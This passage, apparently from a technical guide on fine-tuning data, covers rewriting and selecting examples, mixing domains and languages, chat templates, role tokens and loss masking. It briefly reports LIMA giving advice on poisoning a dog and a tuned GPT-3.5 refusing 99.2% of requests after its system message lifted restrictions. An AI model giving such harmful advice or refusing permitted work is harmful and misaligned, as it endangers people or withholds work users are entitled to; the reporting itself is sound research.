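Rewriting an example can save some of the useful material that would be lost by discarding it. GPT-3 improved when a better model rewrote the answers in its Self-Instruct data. Yang and colleagues tried a more elaborate method on the 123,786 examples that GPT-4o-mini had graded low for rarity, complexity and informativeness. Given these criteria, many had scored low because they were ordinary rather than wrong.

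Their method groups similar examples, picks representatives and merges them. A one-line answer about the shade of trees and another about why cities are hot might become a question about how planting trees cools a city. GPT-4o-mini writes the merged example and checks whether it covers the source material, gives enough context and has an answer that addresses the question. Fixed rules turn each failed check into an instruction for fixing the problem on the next attempt. A second round revises only the answer. The method leaves out code, tables and other material that depends on its exact format.

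The result was 54,888 new examples. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All low-graded examples | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random low-graded examples | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-graded examples rewritten one by one | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Merged without checks and repair | 54,888 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
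| Merged with checks and repair | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| High-graded examples | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Whole collection | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Rewriting examples one at a time did worse than a random sample of the originals. A model can improve the answer to an ordinary request, but the request probably stays ordinary, whereas in Self-Instruct the answers themselves were often wrong. Merging alone did not help either, so the gain seems to come from the checks and repairs.

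The size of that gain is uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained the merged models with only two random seeds, and Mistral's MMLU score after training on the whole collection had a standard deviation of 10.5 points between seeds. For Llama, a lead of 0.6 points over the whole collection means little. When the researchers inspected 30 of the new examples, only 18 had faithful and consistent answers, and 14 passed every criterion. Benchmark scores can evidently rise even when many of the new answers are faulty, which matters if the model will serve people who cannot check its answers.

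### When a small set is enough

If a developer mainly wants answers that people like, about a thousand carefully prepared examples are enough to teach a strong base model to respond like an assistant. A few extra examples can fix a specific gap. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's data, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Small sets of difficult problems have also worked for training reasoning models.

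For a single task with known examples, about 10,000 well-chosen demonstrations can be enough. Ivison and colleagues trained seven models, each on 10,000 examples chosen for one test. These models averaged 50.5, almost the same as a single model trained on 326,000 examples chosen for all seven tests. A general-purpose assistant benefits from more examples. The selection method RDS+ roughly matched training on the whole pool with 326,000 examples and surpassed it only with more than a million.

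Selecting a small training set can take far more computation than training on it. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third of the computation needed to train on it for two epochs. Scoring 5.8 million examples to select 10,000 therefore takes about 190 times as much computation as training on the 10,000. In their tests, the extra computation was worthwhile only when they selected around 326,000 examples or more. A smaller scoring model reduces the computation, and a developer can reuse the results for several models. Without these savings, random selection balanced across sources is a sensible default when computation is limited.

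Small training sets are least suitable where rare failures matter. LIMA, which had 13 refusals in its training data, responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the harmful purpose was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA gave advice on using an antihistamine.

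## Mixing tasks, domains and languages

An assistant has to draft emails, solve equations, fix code and refuse dangerous requests, often in several languages. No single dataset covers all of this, so developers combine several into a mixture, defined by its sources, their proportions and the order in which the model trains on them. The simplest approach is to shuffle all the examples together, but some developers train in stages, with a different mixture in each.

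A domain's share of the training data can be measured in examples or in tokens, and the two can differ widely. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) drew equal numbers of examples from six domains, but general requests made up 33% of the tokens and safety examples 6%. The share of tokens is usually the better guide to a domain's influence, because every response token adds a term to the loss.

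Choosing dataset proportions is hard because data from one domain can improve performance in another, which is called transfer, or reduce it, which is called interference.

### The OLMo 3 mixture

*Olmo 3* (2025) lists every source in the SFT mixture for OLMo 3 Think, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2,268,468 examples.

| Component | Examples | Share | Main sources |
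| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% | OpenThoughts3, SYNTHETIC-2 |
| Code | 669,354 | 30% | Python problems from several collections, Nemotron |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 358,915 | 16% | Tülu 3's prompts, new prompts based on invented personas |
| Languages other than English | 98,597 | 4% | Aya |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% | WildChat, OpenAssistant |
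| Safety | 89,642 | 4% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Tables and the model's identity | 5,271 | 0.2% | TableGPT, 290 prompts about OLMo |

The developers took most of the prompts from existing collections and the responses from other models. QwQ-32B wrote most of the responses about mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Many prompts appear up to 16 times, each time with a different response, so the largest source of mathematics has 752,997 examples but only around 50,000 distinct problems. Programs ran test cases on much of the code and checked whether responses met constraints such as a word limit. The developers also removed prompts unsuited to the model, such as requests for images.

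To decide what to include, they started with a base mixture of 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, which covers mathematics, science and code. For each candidate source, they trained a separate model on the base mixture plus at most 100,000 examples from that source. In two further runs, they replaced the code in the base mixture with code from another source. The table shows some of the results. MATH tests mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and IFEval tests whether a response meets checkable constraints. The average also includes three tests that are not in the table.

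| Training data | Average | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base mixture | 39.2 | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Base and SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| Base and persona constraints | 45.9 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Base and chat | 44.2 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
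| Base and Aya | 41.9 | 54.4 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Base and safety | 40.9 | 53.8 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Base with Nemotron code instead | 34.5 | 48.6 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Base with new Python problems instead | 36.9 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

The persona data gives the clearest case of transfer. Its prompts set constraints on the response, so the large gain on IFEval is unsurprising, but the data also raised MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1. These examples probably taught the model little about law or biology. Answer format may explain part of the MMLU gain, as in Kung and Peng's experiments, because the base mixture gave the model little practice at anything except technical problems.

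The same data also lowered the HumanEval score from 35.4 to 25.0, which looks like interference. Four of the five additions lowered this score. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the score on MBPP, the other programming test, fell by less than a point with the persona data.

These results also show how removing a component from a small mixture affects scores. Without the persona data, the model scores 34.7 points lower on IFEval and 11.7 lower on MMLU, but 10.4 higher on HumanEval. Replacing the original code with Nemotron's lowered the average by 4.7 points, and replacing it with the new Python problems lowered it by 2.3.

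Both replacement sets are still in the final mixture, and the new Python problems are its second-largest source. The developers kept at least part of every dataset they tested because each generally helped on at least one test. This standard is lenient because, with nine tests, even a useless dataset would probably beat the base mixture on one of them by chance. Nemotron's code beat it only on a science test. The experiments also used a checkpoint of OLMo 2, the previous model, and most of them increased the total amount of data as well as changing its content. They therefore give better evidence about whether to include a source than about how much of it to use.

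### Interference and model size

*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tasks interfere with one another by training models on each of three tasks alone and then on all three together. The tasks were following instructions, summarizing news and solving mathematics problems, and the models were versions of the multilingual model Aya 23 with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Joint training lowered the smaller model's best mathematics result by 8% and made its scores fluctuate from run to run. The larger model, also trained jointly, matched its best single-task accuracy of 68% with 11,000 mathematics examples instead of 18,000.

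Each joint mixture contained fewer mathematics examples than the largest single-task set, which may explain some of the smaller model's drop in performance. But the larger model had the same reduction in examples, and its performance did not drop. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2021 that training on many tasks can use up a small model's capacity. This result fits that explanation better than the T5 results did, though it covers only one pair of models and three tasks.

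### Calculating the proportions

Testing every combination of proportions is impractical, because each test requires training a model. Li and colleagues instead estimate how the loss in each domain depends on the mixture, then calculate the proportions that minimize the total. They measure the loss on validation data, which are demonstrations kept out of training. For domain i, their formula is

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

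Here N is the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ is the number from domain i. The term with k and α represents transfer by converting the remaining tokens into an equivalent amount of data from domain i. The loss falls as a power of the sum of Nᵢ and this equivalent amount. C determines the size of the reducible part of the loss, β determines how fast it falls, and E is the part that no amount of data can reduce.

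To fit the formula, the researchers first train the model on a small, equal amount of data from each domain. They then vary one domain at a time, using a third, half, double and triple the original amount of its data while keeping the others fixed. With three domains, this takes 13 short training runs. A standard optimization program finds the proportions with the lowest total loss for the full budget.

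For Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted values for two of the domains were:

| Domain | C | k | α | β | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 1.1562 | 0.1948 | 0.5288 | 0.0510 | 1.0967 |
| Mathematics | 0.7512 | 0.0401 | 0.4467 | 0.0430 | 1.4934 |

Suppose a developer mixes only these two domains and has a budget of 20 million tokens. With an even split, the 10 million tokens of mathematics count as 0.1948 × 10,000,000^0.5288, or about 980, extra tokens of instruction data. The instruction loss is therefore 1.1562 × 10,000,980^−0.0510 + 1.0967, which is 1.605. Repeating the calculation for other splits gives:

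| Share of instruction data | Instruction loss | Mathematics loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.629 | 1.862 | 3.491 |
| 50% | 1.605 | 1.869 | 3.474 |
| 61% | 1.600 | 1.873 | 3.473 |
| 80% | 1.593 | 1.884 | 3.477 |

The total loss is lowest at about 61% instruction data. Instruction data gets the larger share because its loss falls faster, but each additional token helps less than the one before, so mathematics still gets a substantial share. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the best mixture never leaves out a domain whose data would reduce the total loss more than the data it includes.

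In the example, moving from an even split to the optimum lowers the total by only 0.001, so the exact proportions can matter very little. The example also shows almost no transfer, since 10 million tokens of mathematics are worth less than a thousand tokens of instruction data. Yet in the researchers' own measurements, adding instruction data lowered the loss on mathematics and code.

The fitting procedure probably explains this mismatch. Each domain's five parameters are fitted to only five measured losses, which leaves no data to check the fit. The amount of data from the other domains is also the same in all five runs, so the transferred amount is constant too, and the runs cannot show how it grows with more data.

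The resulting proportions still performed well. Li and colleagues compared their method with a search over 21 mixtures of instructions, mathematics and code, using four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. The perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of their mixtures averaged 0.66% higher than that of the best mixture in the search. However, if real losses are as flat near the optimum as in the example, many other mixtures would also come close.

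### Lower loss and better answers

Developers want useful answers, and validation loss is only a substitute for measuring usefulness. Li and colleagues tested the connection between the two on a hand-assembled mixture. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) had published the mixture's 939,344 prompts, so other researchers could try different proportions. The table compares the original proportions with the calculated ones for Llama 3.1 70B. Lower perplexity is better, and the last two columns show results on a test of the same skill.

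| Domain | Share of tokens, % | Perplexity | Test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 16.4 to 19.3 | 3.53 to 3.41 | AGIEval | 47.7 to 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 5.8 to 16.9 | 1.88 to 1.77 | MMLU | 75.4 to 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 57.8 to 12.8 | 1.29 to 1.37 | GSM8K | 86.1 to 80.4 |
| Code | 13.3 to 10.1 | 1.68 to 1.64 | HumanEval | 44.5 to 68.3 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1 to 15.6 | 2.17 to 2.06 | IFEval | 65.3 to 51.2 |
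| Safety | 4.7 to 25.3 | 2.21 to 2.23 | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA | 47.4 to 52.7 |

The average score rose from 61.1 to 63.8, but that gain depends on HumanEval. Without that test, the original mixture would have the higher average, 64.4 to 62.9.

The gap is clearest in the row for precise instructions. With more than seven times the share of this data, the model predicted the validation responses better but met the constraints in IFEval much less often. Li and colleagues suggest that repetition caused this, since they had to repeat the same examples many times to reach the new share. OLMo 3's developers also repeated prompts, but gave each repetition a different response. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts the reference wording, whereas any wording that meets the constraints passes IFEval.

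Giving each domain an equal share of tokens produced the highest average perplexity of the four mixtures tested on this model, but the second-highest average score (63.6). On Orca, a collection based on older instruction datasets, the calculated mixture gave the same model the lowest perplexity but an average score of 54.8, compared with 57.2 for the original proportions. Li and colleagues conclude that the validation data must closely resemble the model's eventual use, and that domains should correspond to skills rather than sources.

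Their method can also optimize the mix for a single domain. When the only goal was to answer medical questions, it recommended 68% general instructions and 32% medical data. Accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 76.4% for training on the same amount of purely medical data. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that a developer can replace two thirds of a specialized dataset with general examples without losing accuracy.

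### Adding languages

Each language can be treated as another domain in the mixture. English demonstrations are plentiful, but good ones in many other languages are expensive to obtain, so developers rely on transfer from English. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this transfer in 2023 with BLOOMZ, a version of the multilingual base model BLOOM tuned on many tasks. According to Shimabucoro and colleagues, such early work found benefits both for the languages in the tuning data and for others. In 2024, Singh and colleagues released the Aya dataset, an open collection for instruction tuning in many languages. It supplied the multilingual part of OLMo 3's mixture, where it also raised the score on AlpacaEval, an English benchmark, from 19.0 to 30.2.

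Two studies from 2024 argued that a mixture needs very little multilingual data. Shaham et al. and Kew et al. reported that a few languages, or about 40 non-English examples in an otherwise English dataset, are enough to make a model follow instructions in many languages. Shimabucoro et al. point out that the earlier studies mostly used models of up to 8 billion parameters, often trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and focused on open-ended chat.

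Their own experiments used full fine-tuning and three tasks. In the main single-task runs, each model trained on 10,000 English examples plus 0 to 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were absent from the fine-tuning data.

For the 7-billion-parameter Aya model, the benefit of more data depended on the task. Non-English examples narrowed the gap to English by 6.8% for instruction following and 8.7% for summarization, and the improvement levelled off at about 400 examples per language. In mathematics, the gap narrowed by 22.7%, but the model needed about 13 times as many examples to reach its best performance. The claim that a small number of examples is enough therefore holds up better for chat than for mathematics.

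The effect of multilingual data again depended on model size. The 35-billion-parameter model performed almost as well after training on English alone as it did with any amount of multilingual data. Performance improved on languages outside the fine-tuning data as well as on those in it, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed as the researchers added data.

The choice of languages also mattered. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on English plus either Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese. For instruction following and summarization, data in Latin script helped little with languages in other scripts. For mathematics, the Spanish and French mixture did slightly better across all languages, at 37.4% compared with 36.6%, but that difference is too small to guide a choice of languages on its own.

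### Answering in the right language and answering well

A user who writes in Arabic needs a good answer in Arabic. A few examples might teach a model to answer in the user's language without improving its knowledge of that language. Shimabucoro and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5, with an automatic 1 for any answer in the wrong language. The table shows average ratings for instruction following.

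| Base model | Examples per added language | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic (not in fine-tuning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 35B | 0 | 4.58 | 4.44 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| Aya 35B | 100 | 4.56 | 4.43 | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| Aya 35B | 5,000 | 4.49 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Aya 7B | 0 | 4.19 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.31 |
| Aya 7B | 100 | 4.09 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.31 |
| Aya 7B | 5,000 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 3.43 |
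| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 4.21 | 3.35 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 4.05 | 3.71 | 2.35 | 1.71 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the 7-billion-parameter Aya model's Chinese rating ranged from 3.10 to 3.30 across three series of experiments that each started with training on English alone.

The difference between the base models is far larger than any effect of the added data. Aya 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size and had the same fine-tuning data, but Aya's rating in Arabic is about twice as high. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect that Llama's pretraining included less multilingual text. Llama's Japanese and Arabic ratings barely changed with 100 examples in each of four languages, although the total of 400 was ten times the 40 that were supposed to be enough. With 20,000 examples, its Arabic rating reached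 only 1.71.

The combined rating does not show whether Llama answered in the wrong language or answered poorly in Arabic. If its Arabic answers were as good as its English ones, an average of 1.44 would mean that about 14% of its answers were in Arabic. If it always answered in Arabic, the answers must have been very poor. A developer would teach the model to match the user's language in the first case and give it more Arabic text to learn from in the second.

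RL can improve a model's accuracy on problems written in a language while making it less likely to respond in that language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used RL to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Ukrainian translations of grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in the model's responses fell from 82.9% to 0.3% because the model switched to reasoning in English. An extra reward for using Ukrainian almost entirely prevented the switch but reduced the accuracy gain. The paper reports that SFT involved the same trade-off and gave lower accuracy than RL.

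The Indian company Gnani.AI saw a similar change in Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) gave it passages and asked questions in Indian languages that the passages answered. After RL, it answered 91.7% of these questions in English, up from 8.7%. Accuracy roughly doubled among the few answers still in the right script. Those may have been the easier questions, but the result gives no sign that the model had lost the ability to read the languages.

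### Languages that are rare in pretraining

The claim that a few examples are enough matters most for languages with little text, and these are the hardest to test. Shimabucoro and colleagues could include only languages with suitable training and test data. Llama's low ratings for Arabic suggest that a small amount of multilingual data works when the model has already learned the language in pretraining, and does much less otherwise. Arabic is widely spoken and written, so the problem is probably worse for languages with less text.

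The developers of Evon continued pretraining on English and Indian text before SFT, rather than relying on SFT to supply the missing knowledge. Their starting model split Indian words into many pieces, averaging 4.97 tokens per Malayalam word, which makes training and use more expensive and means less text fits in the context. Before continuing pretraining, they added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which reduced the Malayalam average to 2.77. By Raj and colleagues' own measurements, the released model scored 5.2 points higher than the starting model on tests in Indian languages and 1.7 points lower in English.

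## Chat templates and role tokens

The model receives every demonstration as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into that sequence. It adds role tokens, special tokens that mark who is speaking or where a turn begins and ends.

The system prompt is content that goes inside the template, usually as the first message. A developer can rewrite it for every conversation without retraining the model. Changing the template is riskier, because the model was trained with one arrangement of markers.

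### A conversation as one sequence

ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, was OpenAI's early attempt to standardize the format of messages. Suppose a conversation has the system prompt "Answer in one sentence." The user has asked for the capital of Australia, the assistant has answered, and the user now asks whether the city is on the coast. In a ChatML-style format, the model receives these pieces in order:

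start token, "system", line break, "Answer in one sentence.", end token, line break, start token, "user", line break, "What is the capital of Australia?", end token, line break, start token, "assistant", line break, "It is Canberra.", end token, line break, start token, "user", line break, "Is it on the coast?", end token, line break, start token, "assistant", line break.

The start token opens a message, the next word names the role, and the end token closes the message. The last three pieces open an assistant's turn but leave it empty. Like a base model, a chat model continues a sequence, and the most likely continuation after this opening is an answer. When the model generates the end token, the program stops generation and shows the user the text. For the next turn, the program adds the new messages to the list and rebuilds the whole sequence.

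Zephyr uses a separate token for each role, while Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of markers around each user message and nothing before the assistant's. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so the markers are a convention introduced by fine-tuning. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* states that either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers, but gives no measurements.

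### How the markers get their function

For each token in its vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embedding of a newly added start token carries no information about conversations. The word "assistant" after it may help the model somewhat, since that word occurs in ordinary text.

During SFT, the model learns to use the markers by predicting the responses that follow them. Even when the loss mask excludes the markers, the model still uses them to predict the response, so training changes their embeddings and the weights that process them to make the responses more likely. After many demonstrations in which an answer follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, that marker alone makes the model likely to produce an answer.

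A model has to learn to output the end token. If it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would choose the end token about once in 100,000 positions and would rarely stop. SFT teaches the model to stop by treating the end token as the last token of each response. But if the model gives the end token a probability of 0.8 where the answer should end, one in five sampled answers will continue past that point.

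A developer can also copy a template from one model to another with a function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*. The function updates the receiving model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model must still be trained on any tokens that are new to it before it can use them properly.

### Tool calls and hidden reasoning

An assistant's turn can now contain text meant for a program, or reasoning that the user shouldn't see. Harmony, the format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, has separate markers for these. It also has five roles, and if their instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The "system" message contains the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools, while the "developer" message contains what most people call the system prompt.

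Each assistant message also belongs to one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" mainly for calls to the developer's functions, and "final" for the answer. If a user asks about the weather in Oslo, for example, the model first writes in the analysis channel that it needs the weather function. It then opens a message in the commentary channel, names the function as the recipient, writes "Oslo" in a structured data format, and ends the message with a special call token. The program stops generation, runs the function, adds the result as a message whose role is the function's name, and opens another assistant turn. The model writes its answer in the final channel and ends with a return token.

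The return token signals the program to stop, so it belongs at the end of a training example. When the program stores the answer in the conversation, it should replace the return token with the ordinary end token. It should also drop the earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but it must keep the reasoning between tool calls because the model hasn't finished reasoning.

OpenAI did not train the reasoning of its gpt-oss models to the same safety standards as their final answers, and it advises developers not to show the reasoning to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning could reveal rules from the developer's instructions.

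Separate markers for reasoning also affect prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the response and the model continues. Hugging Face explains that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block, so the model can't reason there before answering. Templates for Qwen and Gemma models have a separate field for reasoning, which a developer can prefill instead.

### Common faults

| Fault | Likely symptom |
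| --- | --- |
| Different templates in training and use | Much worse answers or faulty tool calls |
| Duplicated start-of-text token | Lower quality, often with no error message |
| No opening for the assistant's turn | The model continues the user's message |
| End token never trained | The model finishes its answer and keeps writing |
| Program watches for the wrong end token | The same, although the model has learned to stop |
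| Reasoning removed between tool calls | The model loses information it needs to continue |

Duplicated start tokens usually come from applying the chat template first and tokenizing the text in a separate step. Many templates put a start token at the beginning of the text, and some tokenizers add the same token by default, so the model may receive two.

A developer can tell the two stopping faults apart by looking at the raw output. If the end token appears and the text continues after it, the fault is in the program. If the token never appears, the model probably hasn't learned to produce it. Template mismatches can be harder to notice because the answers may remain readable. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that the wrong format will at least make function calling worse.

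### Removing the template

A template can change what a model writes about itself even when the weights and question stay the same. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters alongside their tuned versions. The tuned models answered with and without their chat templates, while the base models received only plain text. The prompts included ten that invited the model to describe itself, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", and each model answered every prompt ten times.

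Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or a claim of experience ("I feel"). Its disclaimer labels matched a person's on all 87 answers checked. The table gives the results for the prompts about the model itself.

| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, no template | 36% | 15% |
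| Tuned model, with template | 53% | 1% |

Maczan calls the chat template a switch, which describes its effect on claims of experience better than its effect on disclaimers. Removing the template lowered the disclaimer rate by about a third, but the tuned models still disclaimed three times as often as the base models. Training had therefore changed how the models described themselves by default, and the template strengthened the change. The models had gone through several kinds of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from SFT.

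In three of the tuned models, Maczan also calculated the average difference in internal activity between answers with and without disclaimers. Adding this difference to the models' activity while they answered without a template raised their disclaimer rates at least as high as with a template. Gemma 2 9B's rate, for instance, rose from 52% to 75%. A random change of the same size had little effect in two models but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, which Maczan could not explain.

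These results are a reason not to treat a model's statements about its feelings as direct evidence that it has any. But ten prompts are a small sample, and larger models may behave differently.

### Relabelling an error

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the role label around a mistake. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which the model failed to correct it in the next two turns. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any mistake, either immediately or after repeating the statement word for word as a user message, a tool result or a "memory" in a system message.

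The table shows how often a judge model found that the answer explicitly rejected the false statement. Each row covers 30 problems.

| Model and task | Only in own reasoning | User | Tool | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
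| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gains in these 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations, one of which involved gpt-oss-20B, already had high rates without relabelling.

Repeating a statement also draws attention to it, so the researchers ran two controls with Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the statement inside the model's reasoning added only 7 points. Putting it between markers with no role raised the rate from 17% to as much as 40%, while the memory version reached 70%. The system role doesn't explain all of the remaining 30 points, because replacing the word "memory" with a nonsense word worked less well.

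The title's "illusion" is about whether models can find their errors. Relabelling barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives models much more practice responding to other people's messages than criticizing their own reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it. They also selected problems on which the models failed, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

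Labels also affected whether a model accepted a false statement. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, it adopted a false statement from its own reasoning about 83% of the time. When the statement came from a user, tool or memory, the model adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. Instructing it to treat the memory as true raised that figure to 70%.

### The same words from the user and the assistant

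The sentence "I will send the report on Friday" is a promise by the user if it appears in a user's turn and by the assistant if it appears in an assistant's turn. Because the words are identical, only the role tokens and the position of the message indicate to a model who made the promise.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 150 texts. They put each text in an assistant, user or system message and asked the model who had written it. The model had not necessarily generated the text, so its style gave no reliable clue, and only the assistant label made "you" the right answer.

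Seven models reliably recognized the assistant's messages as their own, most of them only after reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in an assistant message and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere. In thirteen models, including these seven, internal activity clearly distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. The other six models therefore represented the difference but did not use it to answer the question.

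The researchers then edited this activity in six of the seven models that recognized their own messages. When they gave an assistant message the relevant features of a user message, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models identify user messages as their own, though the effect varied widely. Answers to questions about the message's content stayed at least 93% correct, so the edits had not simply damaged the models.

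A number-guessing game tested whether models use the difference between user and assistant messages without being asked about it directly. In one message, the writer claimed to have chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the assistant wrote that message, and make a guess if the user wrote it. Some models passed this test, and editing the role features changed whether they acted as the chooser or the guesser.

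Recognition also depended on the order of messages. In the main experiment, the test message opened the conversation, and neither Gemma-4-31B nor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognized its messages. Both did when the test message was a reply to a user's request. A model that fails one version of the test may therefore still have learned something about roles.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

Lambert writes that modern models follow their chat format with perfect consistency, but a model can produce well-formed turns without relying on the role tokens to decide whose instructions to follow. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message was only input for that task. For example, if the task was to classify questions, the right response to "What if humans could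 live forever?" was "Hypothetical".

When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the tuned model's responses hardly changed. The model had seemed to have learned the distinction between the messages, but it had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appear. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem.

The model also used another shortcut, giving special weight to text near the beginning of the sequence. On a simple test that asked whether the user's message contained a password, putting general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the task had much less effect. Even with no added text, shifting the numbers that encode each token's position made the model less likely to follow the system message.

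In ordinary demonstrations, the system message comes first and contains typical instructions, so a model can fit the data without learning what the role tokens mean. Wang and colleagues improved the separation between system and user text by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the two, which gives the model a clearer signal than a few marker tokens do.

Training aimed at roles can make a model less sensitive to them. Researchers tuned GPT-3.5 to keep to its developer's restrictions when a user asked it to ignore them. When the system message itself lifted the restrictions, the tuned model still refused 99.2% of requests, up from 74% before tuning.

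### The assistant in the user's turn

Training on the assistant's messages can also affect a model's predictions about the user. Tuned models can write plausible single requests, as Magpie showed, but they are worse at playing the user over a conversation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users wrote long, polite messages full of explanations, much like an assistant's.

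Nguyen (2026) measured a subtler effect in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*. In each prompt, a user describes a harmless and a harmful task, flips a coin to choose between them, and stops just before giving the result. The model then predicts the next word. The 400 prompts vary the order of the tasks and which side of the coin stands for which task, so a preference for the word "heads" cancels out.

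Base models predicted the two outcomes almost equally often, but most tuned models predicted the harmless task more often. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless task an average probability of about 83%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 54%. The user's coin flip doesn't depend on the assistant's preferences, so these models had not fully separated the two roles.

SFT may not cause this preference. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct has a public checkpoint from each stage of training, and the preference was absent after SFT and appeared only after preference training. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 never developed it, possibly because its preference data compared the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct in chat. Nguyen also cites a study by G. and Lindsey (2026) in which SFT taught a model to recognize its own text only in the assistant's turn, and preference training extended that recognition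 to other parts of the conversation.

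## The loss function and training settings

Once a chat template has turned a conversation into one sequence, a loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to predict. The mask gives each token tᵢ a value mᵢ, which is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_i m_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}), \qquad M = \sum_i m_i$$

The usual mask is 1 for everything the assistant writes, including the end token, and 0 for system prompts, user messages and tool results.

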